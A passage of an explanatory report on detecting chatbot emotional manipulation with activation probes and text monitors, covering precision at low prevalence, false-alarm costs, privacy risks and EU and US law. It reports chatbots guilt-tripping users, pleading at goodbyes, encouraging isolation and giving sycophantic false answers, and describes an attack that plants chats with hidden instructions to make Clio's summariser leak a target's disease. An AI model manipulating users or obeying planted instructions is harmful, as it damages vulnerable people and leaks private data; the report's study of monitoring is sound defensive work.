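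This method would suit manipulation detection well. In a conversation about loneliness, the user's message and a sentence of comfort would be labeled harmless, while a later sentence telling the user that they don't need their friends would be labeled harmful. With a single label for the whole conversation, the probe could learn to associate all three with manipulation.

The Beam probe also keeps a small running memory that it updates at every token, so its score for a sentence can depend on what happened many turns earlier. This might help detect dependency-building within one conversation. To follow a user across weeks of separate conversations, an operator would have to save that memory or the scores, which raises privacy problems.

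The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations. This is one of the strongest results for probes over text monitors, but the probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks, which may explain much of its lead. To repeat the result for manipulation, a company would need a similar amount of labelled examples, and nobody seems to have that many.

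Speed no longer seems to be a serious obstacle. Beam's output slowed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor for the probe. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, describes a similar system for 29 open models that adds less than 0.5% to the cost of serving them. It also mentions earlier industrial systems of this type at Anthropic and Alibaba.

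*Undercurrent* (2026) presents a software library for connecting probes to a live model. It separates probes that can stop a reply partway through from probes that only observe. A detector for guilt trips might need to stop the reply before the user sees it, while one for dependency-building could observe in the background. Operators must also choose whether the system lets a reply through or blocks it when a probe takes too long. The library includes no trained probes, so someone would still have to build the manipulation detector.

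The probe would also need regular maintenance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that activation monitors depend on how one version of a model represents information. Companies often fine-tune their models or compress them to save memory, and either change could make a probe less reliable without anyone noticing. A text monitor avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's activations.

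### Getting enough good labels

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled Google's short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble them. Even in cybersecurity, the line between harmful and harmless can be unclear, since the same code may help a defender or an attacker. But an expert can usually tell whether a request breaks the written policies on what a model may help with.

Experts on emotional conversations agree less often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. If half of the replies were desirable, two clinicians would agree on 50% by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.42 to 0.54. However well a probe learned one clinician's labels, its labels would often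 differ from another clinician's.

The quality of training examples may be a bigger problem than their number. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with only 1 to 10 positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. One task was to detect spam. The other was to detect when Llama 3.3 70B gave a false answer under pressure, for example because the user's boss believed it. This behavior is close to sycophantic agreement.

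Training on all the available negative examples, instead of only as many as the few positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. Doubling the positive examples with spam written by GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Generating 10 or 20 times as many hurt performance, probably because the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style.

This would be useful for a companion app with many ordinary replies and perhaps a few confirmed cases of a rare kind of manipulation. But spam is a fairly easy concept for a language model, and the extra negative examples didn't consistently help when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their email probes on text messages. The method also depends on the negative examples being correctly labeled. If nobody has checked the ordinary replies, some of them will contain manipulation, and the probe will learn to ignore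 it.

Dependency-building is also harder to label than Google's multi-turn attacks, which began innocently but eventually became explicitly malicious. A chatbot that slowly becomes a user's only confidant may never write anything explicitly manipulative.

### What companies use for emotional harm

As of December 2026, no company appears to have published a production monitor that reads activations for sycophancy, emotional reliance or manipulation. Companies don't publish everything they run, so one may exist. The closest published example is probably Anthropic's "strategic manipulation" feature, which the company used on transcripts from training rather than on live conversations.

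Existing general-purpose probes don't specifically detect emotional manipulation in a model's replies. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a system that sorts users' requests into seven risk categories, including sexual content, cybersecurity and animal abuse. One category, unethical behaviour, might cover requests for help manipulating someone. The system scores the model's replies only for general safety and made-up information. A developer could train it to detect manipulative replies, but would first need labelled examples.

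OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on emotional reliance. Its guide distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. The company warns that when cases are this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

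These figures describe users, but OpenAI also measures the chatbot's replies. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to about 80% fewer replies in live traffic that fell short of its guide on emotional reliance. It doesn't give the rate before the update, so we can't tell how many such replies remain. It also doesn't explain how its system identifies them in live traffic.

Before release, OpenAI tests its models by having language models grade the text of their replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, these graders rated the updated model as following the guide 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations.

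Human experts found a smaller improvement, counting 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o in a comparison on 507 replies. The automated grading used a different older model, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to rely on the automated grades alone.

OpenAI also reroutes some sensitive live conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. Rerouting seems a better first use for a manipulation probe than interrupting people with a warning. If the probe wrongly reroutes a harmless conversation, the user gets a reply from a different model, which is usually a minor problem.

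People also review conversations, but there are far too many to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A probe could help such a team by ranking the worst conversations higher for review than the current system does, even if it weren't accurate enough to act alone.

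## How false alarms depend on how rare manipulation is

A review team that can't read millions of messages needs most of the conversations it receives to be worth reading. The share that are is the monitor's precision, and it depends on how common manipulation is as well as on how good the monitor is. If $\pi$ is the prevalence of manipulation, $r$ is the share of manipulative conversations that the monitor catches (its recall) and $f$ is its false positive rate, then

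$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the share of all conversations that the monitor flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

### A million conversations

Nobody seems to have published error rates for a manipulation probe on live chats, so this example uses the rates of Google's cyberattack probe, only as an illustration. That probe missed about 26% of multi-turn attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are manipulative, or 1,000 in a million. A manipulation monitor with the same error rates would catch about 740 of those 1,000 and flag about 7,000 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are manipulative, would be about 10%.

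Emotional conversations would make the false alarm problem worse. Google's probe flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations that resembled attacks. If 50,000 of the harmless chats resemble manipulation and the monitor flags 11.5% of them, it raises about 12,400 false alarms in total and its precision falls to about 6%. About 46% of the false alarms come from those 50,000 chats, which are 5% of the traffic.

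The operator could send every flagged conversation to a second judge. Srivastav and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 12% of manipulative ones, averaged over ten kinds of manipulation. A judge with those rates would keep about 650 of the 740 correct flags and 700 of the 7,000 false ones. Precision would rise to about 48%, but recall would fall to about 65%, because the judge would wrongly reject about 90 manipulative conversations in addition to the 260 that the probe missed.

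The table gives the precision at three levels of prevalence.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Probe alone | Probe alone, with 50,000 emotional chats | Probe and second judge, without the emotional chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 38% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 6% | 48% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes that the probe and the judge make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because both could easily flag a sincere "I'll miss you" as manipulation. If the judge also flagged half of the probe's false alarms instead of a tenth, precision at 0.1% prevalence would be 16% rather than 48%.

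Catching more manipulation barely raises precision. Even a probe that caught all 1,000 cases would have a precision of 12.5%. For half of its flags to be correct without a second judge, the probe in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%, a tenth of the borrowed figure. For 90% to be correct, it could flag only about one in 12,000 harmless conversations.

The monitor's flags would be correct more often on companion apps, where manipulation is more common. At the 31% rate in the farewell audit, about 74% of the replies it flagged would be manipulative, even if it flagged 11.5% of harmless replies and missed 26% of manipulative ones.

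### How text monitors did on ten kinds of manipulation

Srivastav and colleagues studied how well text monitors find covert influence when it is rare. Emotional manipulation was one of their ten categories. They didn't test activation probes, but precision is calculated the same way for probes and text monitors.

To check that public models do these things, the researchers wrote five prompts for each category and gave them to three models. Every model showed the behaviour at least once in each category it was tested on. For example, when a user felt bad about ordering a family-size pizza, Grok 3 described them as "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". The researchers chose prompts likely to produce such replies, so the results don't show how often models behave this way.

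Two small models generated the test set by answering 4,000 prompts, 400 per category, and were told to manipulate the user in about half of the replies. Each category covered two topics. For emotional manipulation, the models made users feel guilty when the users sounded vulnerable about food in one half of the data and about work in the other.

On the topic they weren't trained on, the simple text classifiers' F1 scores fell below 0.15 in several categories. Their false alarms included harmless answers to questions such as what right-wing extremists think about immigration, because those answers contain the same language as propaganda.

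Language-model judges did better, especially when their prompt described the kind of manipulation to look for. Without that description, GPT-4.1's average false positive rate rose from 10% to 19% and its miss rate from 12% to 20%, while the miss rate of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rose from 22% to 52%. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten descriptions at once lowered its miss rate to 9% but raised its false positive rate to 29%.

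The averages hide a different pattern for emotional manipulation:

| Judge | Harmless replies flagged, category named | Manipulative replies missed, category named | Harmless replies flagged, category not named | Manipulative replies missed, category not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 23% | 10% | 13% |
| o3 | 9% | 22% | 7% | 31% |
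| Claude Opus 4 | 11% | 14% | 91% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 and Mistral Medium 3 did slightly better overall without being told to look for emotional manipulation, while Claude Opus 4 flagged nearly everything. An operator would therefore have to test the judge and prompt it chooses. Newer models may do better than any of these.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Each label recorded whether the researchers had told the model to manipulate the user, not whether it did. When three people checked 40 of the emotional replies, they agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the label in 10% of cases. When the category was named, each of the ten judges in the main comparison flagged 8% to 12% of the emotional replies labelled harmless. They may all have flagged some of the same mislabelled replies.

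The test is also too small to show that a judge is good enough for live use. It has about 200 harmless replies per category. GPT-4.1 flagged none of them in two of the categories, but its true false-alarm rate there could still be 1.5%. To be reasonably confident that a rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms and almost no labelling errors.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that precision falls sharply when manipulation is rare, unless the false positive rate is extremely low. With GPT-4.1's rates for emotional manipulation, precision is 89% when half of the replies are manipulative but under 1% when one in a thousand is. They call their test a best case because the manipulation was obvious and each conversation had only one turn.

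They also argue that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the EU AI Act, depend on reliable detection, which current methods can't provide. They attribute this gap to the methods rather than the law, and suggest combining better training, live monitoring, audits and oversight.

This seems right for rare manipulation by a general assistant, but too pessimistic about the worst products. The companion-app audit used only 200 short conversations per app and found that more than half of the farewells on two apps were manipulative. An investigator can establish that an app often manipulates people without being able to identify every instance.

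### Harmless conversations that look manipulative

The figure of 50,000 emotional chats was an assumption, but it isn't extravagant, since about 6% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's study sought personal guidance. Several kinds of harmless conversation are likely to cause false alarms:

- **Grief support.** A chatbot tells someone whose mother has died that it will be there whenever they want to talk. The same words could encourage dependence in a conversation where the user is trying to leave.
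- **Romance fiction.** A user asks for a scene in which a jealous lover begs someone to stay. The pleading is aimed at a character.
- **Rehearsing a hard talk.** A user asks the chatbot to play their father so that they can practise saying they won't be home for Christmas. A convincing performance might include a guilt trip.
- **Describing an abusive partner.** The chatbot repeats the partner's threats in order to explain them. It may also advise the user to get away from the partner, which could look like an attempt to isolate them.
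- **Deserved praise.** The user's essay really is excellent, and the chatbot says so.

A monitor can handle some of these if it reads the whole conversation, but companion apps have harder cases. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, describes a user who wanted to make their companion "healthily possessive" and users whose companions showed guilt or overly intense attachment that they hadn't asked for. A jealous message that one user requested could disturb another. Even a request doesn't show that the message is harmless, because a person can ask for possessiveness and still be harmed by it.

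An evaluation should therefore report the false positive rate for each of these groups. A monitor could flag one grief conversation in five and still have a low average false positive rate if most of the test conversations are about coding.

### What a false alarm costs

At 10% precision, the monitor raises about nine false alarms for every correct flag. Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the help to one manipulated user outweighs the combined harm to nine others. The amount of harm depends on the response to a flag.

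| Response to a flag | What happens when the flag is wrong |
|---|---|
| Silent log | The user notices nothing, but the operator has singled out and stored a private conversation |
| Changed reply | The user may get a colder or vaguer answer without knowing why |
| Switch of model | The chatbot's tone or ability may change in the middle of a conversation |
| Warning | The operator tells the user that sincere comfort may have been manipulative |
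| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation, and the reviewer's time is wasted |

A precision of 10% is probably acceptable for a silent log that the operator uses only for statistics. It is too low for warnings shown to users, because nine out of ten would be wrong and users would soon learn to ignore them. Human review is limited mainly by time. At five minutes per conversation, reading all the flagged conversations in the example would take about 645 hours, or about 113 hours if a second judge filtered them first.

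Some users object strongly even to a switch of model, as a dispute in 2025 showed. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that ChatGPT could switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" and would tell users which model was active if they asked.

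The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had originally described the measure as a response to "acute distress". Emotional topics are far more common than acute distress, so a rule that covers them would affect many more conversations. The system responded to the subject of a conversation rather than to manipulation by the chatbot, but a manipulation monitor with many false alarms would interrupt similar chats.

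TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users couldn't turn the switching off and found it hard to tell when it happened, with one complaining of "silent overrides". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

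*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts from the #keep4o campaign, in which users tried to save GPT-4o from retirement. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 4,540 (7.9%) were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes. In these posts, users often complained that replies had become more rigid or less capable. Nearly twice as many posts were about how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it.

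These numbers show that the complaints were persistent, but not how many ChatGPT users shared them. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, and people who were happy with the switching had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also didn't measure how often the switch improved a reply.

Some of the anger might be avoidable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied the reaction to GPT-4o's earlier removal, in August 2025, and found that users resented losing their choice of model without notice. An operator could tell users when it switches models and let them switch back, though the people most attached to a manipulative chatbot might be the first to switch back.

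A false alarm can also slow the reply, which would be unwelcome for someone in distress. OpenAI later stopped automatically sending free users' queries to reasoning models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests this was probably because the answers were slow. The decision wasn't a response to the dispute over emotional conversations.

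### What a miss costs

The complaints about switching are minor compared with the worst cases a monitor could miss, such as that of the person in the Stanford logs who died by suicide. But most misses would matter much less. In the farewell experiment, people spent an average of under a minute and a half of extra time with Jessie after a manipulative reply.

For cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. How those weights compare a single miss with a single false alarm depends on how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, there would be 999 harmless prompts for each attack, so the weights would treat each miss as about 100 times as bad as each false alarm.

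That ratio seems too high for a single clingy goodbye if the response is a warning, because a wrong warning may do more harm than another minute in a chat. It could easily be too low for a chatbot that spends weeks encouraging someone to cut off their friends. An operator would do better to set a separate threshold for each of these behaviours than a single one for "manipulation".

The monitor also has more than one chance to catch harm that builds up over weeks. An operator could therefore act only when the monitor flags at least three of a user's last ten conversations. Assuming the borrowed rates and independent errors, the operator would act on nearly every user whose ten conversations were all manipulative, but on only about one in 25,000 users whose ten were all harmless. If the operator acted on single flags instead, a user with 250 harmless conversations would have an 83% chance of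 at least one false alarm.

This rule works much less well for people whose conversations are usually emotional. At an 11.5% false positive rate, about one in ten of them would reach three flags in ten conversations. The true share is probably higher, because whatever caused a false flag in one conversation about a parent's death is likely to be present in the same person's next conversation.

### Comparing versions of a model

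An operator may only want to know whether a new version of its chatbot manipulates people less. It then doesn't need to know which flags are correct, as long as it can account for the false ones. The share of conversations that a monitor flags is

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

If the monitor has the same error rates on versions A and B, the difference between their flag rates is

$$q_A - q_B = (r-f)(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

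With the borrowed rates, $r - f$ is about 0.73, so the measured difference is about a quarter smaller than the true one but has the right sign. Suppose an update reduces manipulation from 0.2% to 0.1%. In a million conversations with each version, flags fall from about 8,470 to 7,730. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 250, so the operator can be confident of an improvement, even though at least four in five flags are wrong. With only 10,000 conversations each, the counts would be about 85 and 77, a difference that chance could easily produce.

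Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives an estimate of the true prevalence, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, a flag rate of 0.773% gives a corrected rate of (0.00773 − 0.007) / (0.74 − 0.007), or 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model judges, estimates their error rates from labelled examples and adds confidence intervals.

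When manipulation is rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the false positive rate were actually 0.6% instead of 0.7%, the same number of flags would imply a prevalence of 0.24%. If it were 0.8%, the estimated prevalence would be negative. To measure a false positive rate near 0.7% to within 0.05 percentage points, the operator would need people to check about 107,000 harmless conversations.

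*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical method, which Pinterest uses to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Posts with higher automated risk scores are more likely to be sampled, which made the samples in three policy areas 6 to 11 times richer in violations. A language model, which the company checks against human experts, labels whether each sampled post breaks the rules. Pinterest then weights each post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. It never uses the labels to act against a post or a user.

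A manipulation probe could supply the risk score. In the million-conversation example, people might read every tenth flagged conversation and every thousandth unflagged one, about 1,770 in all. They would find about 74 manipulative conversations among the flagged ones they read, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 740 among all flagged conversations. The 260 that the probe missed are harder to estimate, because a sample of 992 unflagged conversations would usually contain none of them. If the readers labelled the sample correctly, the overall estimate would still be correct on average, but the probe's mistakes would make it noisier. It would usually be too low and occasionally much too high.

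Comparing flag rates between model versions can be misleading if the monitor's error rates differ between them. Suppose a new version manipulates half as often as the old one, at a rate of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, but its warmer tone raises the monitor's false positive rate from 0.7% to 0.8%. Flags per million would increase from about 7,730 to 8,370, making the new version look more manipulative than the old one.

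*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this problem. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology exam questions, but a language-model judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points.

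Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence, but left Gemma anywhere from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method started from human labels for each model and used the judge only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. An operator comparing chatbot versions would therefore need a new set of human labels for each version.

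A flag rate of zero can mislead too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction chatbots. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, although people had found some. It caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, so its score of zero did not rule out a high true rate. If a new version of a companion chatbot stopped pleading at goodbyes and started writing "I want to say one more thing", a monitor trained on pleading could wrongly report that manipulation had disappeared.

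## Privacy and the law on reading emotional conversations

To measure how often a monitor is wrong, someone has to read and label conversations. This weakens the common argument that activation monitoring is private because the probe is applied to the model and no person reads the chat. A probe can score a reply in memory without showing it to anyone, but so can a text classifier. The privacy comes from not storing anything and not involving people, rather than from using activations. The model also computes its activations from what the user wrote, so they aren't only about the model.

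### Recovering the conversation from activations

A computer can often turn activations back into text, even though they are meaningless lists of numbers to a person. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. It also presents an algorithm that recovers the prompt.

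The algorithm recovers a message one token at a time, because each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Suppose a model's vocabulary is just "please", "don't" and "leave", and an attacker has stolen the activations for "don't leave". The attacker runs each word through the model, and only "don't" reproduces the first stolen activation. They then try each word after "don't", and only "leave" reproduces the second. For a message of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this takes at most $T \times V$ attempts, or a million for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Guessing whole messages could take $V^T$ attempts.

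Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a very small model, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. An attacker needs a copy of the model and the activation for every token at one layer. The last token's activation is enough to identify the prompt in principle, but the researchers don't offer an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

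*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on much longer messages. One attack recovered most of a 4,112-token medical consultation from activations in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token-matching score of about 87 out of 100. Another doesn't need the model's weights. The attacker collects activations for their own texts and trains a second model to translate activations back into words. This attack scored about 82 on inputs of around 1,000 tokens.

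Dong and colleagues include an outside safety auditor with permission to see the activations as one of the attackers they consider. A company therefore can't protect its users by sending an auditor activations instead of chats. The researchers also tested four defences, including adding noise and compressing the numbers. None stopped the attack that works without the weights unless it badly damaged the model's usefulness.

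Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, concluded that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text. Storing only a list of active SAE features might not be much safer. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) found that for images, most of the leakage, including of people's identities, came from which units were active. This may not hold for text, but a list that includes features for grief and pleading is revealing even if nobody can reconstruct the words.

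Operators rarely have a good reason to store activations, which they can recompute if they have the text and the same version of the model. One layer of Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, which take about 8,000 bytes at two bytes each, while a token of English text takes about four bytes. Storing that layer's activations would therefore take about 2,000 times as much space as storing the conversation, and they would reveal much of the same information.

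### A score can be sensitive too

A high score for "vulnerable user" may reveal something the person has told nobody else, even though nobody can reconstruct a conversation from a single score. If the score is wrong, the person may never find out. The probes that estimate a listener's personality during persuasion raise the same problem. They weren't reliable, but a company could still treat someone differently because of a probe's score.

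It's better to label a chatbot's reply as using guilt than to label a user as lonely, because the first label describes the product rather than a person. Scores for replies can still reveal something about the user, though. A user whose companion keeps begging them to stay is probably in an emotional relationship with it, and a badly trained probe may track the user's mood anyway. *Undercurrent*, the software library for live probes, comes with advice against covert surveillance and inferring sensitive traits, but the advice can't stop an operator from doing either.

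### What the operator keeps

The privacy risk depends mostly on what remains after the monitor has run.

| Design | What a leak could expose | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Score and discard | Total counts, if the operator keeps them | How many replies the monitor flagged, and how it handles test conversations |
| Stored scores | Which users the monitor flagged, and when | Trends and repeated flags, but not whether a flag was correct |
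| Stored activations | Much or all of the conversation | Whether a new probe would have caught old cases |
| Human review of flagged chats | The conversations and the reviewers' notes | Whether the flags were correct, but not what the monitor missed |
| Aggregate analysis | Mostly broad patterns, though sometimes a person's details | Common problems, but not individual cases |

An operator that discards scores immediately cannot detect dependency that builds over weeks. To act after three flags in ten conversations, it would need to keep each user's last ten yes-or-no results. It could store these on the user's device, or delete the oldest result when a new one comes in. Either would reveal much less than a permanent record.

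Some companies keep the scores they give a conversation for longer than its text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that when its systems flag a consumer's chat as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. If it kept both for the maximum time, nobody could check the scores against the conversation for the last five years. These rules cover policy violations and don't show that Anthropic stores scores for loneliness or attachment. It would be fairer to delete scores like those no later than the text.

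An operator can also check its monitor without keeping everyone's conversations. In the previous section's sampling example, people had to read about 1,770 chats, and volunteers might be able to provide that many. But people with the most private conversations may be the least likely to volunteer, which would make the measured error rates less reliable.

### Studying conversations in bulk

Anthropic designed a system called Clio to find patterns across millions of chats without people reading them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which reports what people search for in aggregate. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe four main steps:

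1. A small language model summarises an aspect of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Another model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar ones. Clio drops groups that contain too few chats or users.
3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
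4. A language model rates each description's privacy from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more is acceptable.

An operator could use Clio to check whether a chatbot discouraged people from leaving. However, Clio protects individuals by dropping groups of chats below a minimum size, which also hides rare problems. If 0.01% of 100,000 chats were manipulative, there would be ten of them, and a minimum size of 50 would exclude them even if they all ended up in one group.

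Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the same rule. Suppose the attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to know their disease. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 identical chats that mention those details, so the group is kept only if the target's chat joins it. The 49 chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the disease in its description.

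On a local copy of Clio, this attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of invented medical chats, and the attacker's answers were almost always correct. The success rate fell when Clio processed more chats. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. In August 2026, it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that hired testers couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test didn't cover a researcher who plants chats in their own study. The attack seems less worrying than a leak of the raw chats because it requires access to the published descriptions and some knowledge of the target, but it shows that aggregating chats doesn't guarantee anonymity.

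### When the company is sold

A company's promises about user data may not hold after it goes bankrupt. Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put the app up for auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also linked chats to profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores, possibly created for safety, that the company had given to users it flagged.

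Character.AI's privacy policy had said that the company did not sell personal information for money. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of its chat logs. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening offer of $10 million didn't require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general, the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

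The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will run the app and users will keep access to their chats. It also says that no accounts of under-18 users will transfer. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

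Leaving out minors' accounts improves on the original plan, but it works only if the company knows which users are minors. A child who gave a false age might not be excluded. An adult's account might also contain chats from when they were 15, and the states argue that the law bars the sale of those too.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, with a similar harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

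Jessie's guilt trip might meet the first part of the test, but another minute in a chat is hardly significant harm. A companion that talks someone out of seeing their friends for months would be a much stronger case. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, and it's unclear whether it counts as a social situation.

Neither ban requires companies to monitor conversations, although a company that doesn't may struggle to know whether it is complying. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because it calls on companies that sign it to monitor their most capable models after release and lists harmful manipulation as a risk. But it defines that risk in terms of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so it isn't aimed at a companion chatbot manipulating one lonely user.

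The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. It bans this in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, operators must tell people about it. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the definition covers inferring emotions from the way someone types but not from the text they write, because written text isn't biometric data.

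A probe that detects sadness in a typed chat is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act. A probe in a voice chatbot would probably count as one if it used the user's tone of voice. This distinction is odd, because a month of someone's typed personal messages may reveal more about their feelings than their face does.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers a score as soon as the operator can link it to a person. Its definition of health data includes information that reveals someone's mental health, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals such facts only indirectly. A score for depression would very likely qualify, so the operator would need the user's explicit consent or another narrow exception. It is less clear whether a score for loneliness would qualify.

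Using such scores to evaluate a person's health or behaviour would also be profiling. The GDPR gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them, and restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account might be significant enough to count, but rewriting one reply probably isn't. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, which favours discarding scores. The GDPR doesn't require anyone to look for manipulation.

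### What California and New York require

Two American states require a kind of monitoring of the user, not of the chatbot. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

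California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes a similar duty. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information. This is a useful model for privacy because the state can track the totals without seeing who was in distress. The law also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

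Neither law specifies how to detect these messages, so operators could use a text classifier or a probe. New York's definition of emotion recognition includes text, unlike the EU's, but the state's law uses the term to help define AI companions and doesn't restrict emotion recognition itself. Most importantly, neither law requires operators to check whether their chatbots use guilt or encourage dependence. A company could make every required referral even if its chatbot begged users to stay each time they said goodbye.

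### Using the same signal to keep people talking

A company can use a probe that detects emotional attachment to protect users or to make money from them. If the probe shows that a user is becoming dependent, a safety team might change the chatbot to encourage less attachment, while a growth team might choose that moment to offer a subscription.

The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used could make a model more or less relationship-seeking, so a company with the same tool could choose the strength that maximises attachment. It might want to do this because manipulative replies kept people on the app longer in the farewell experiment.

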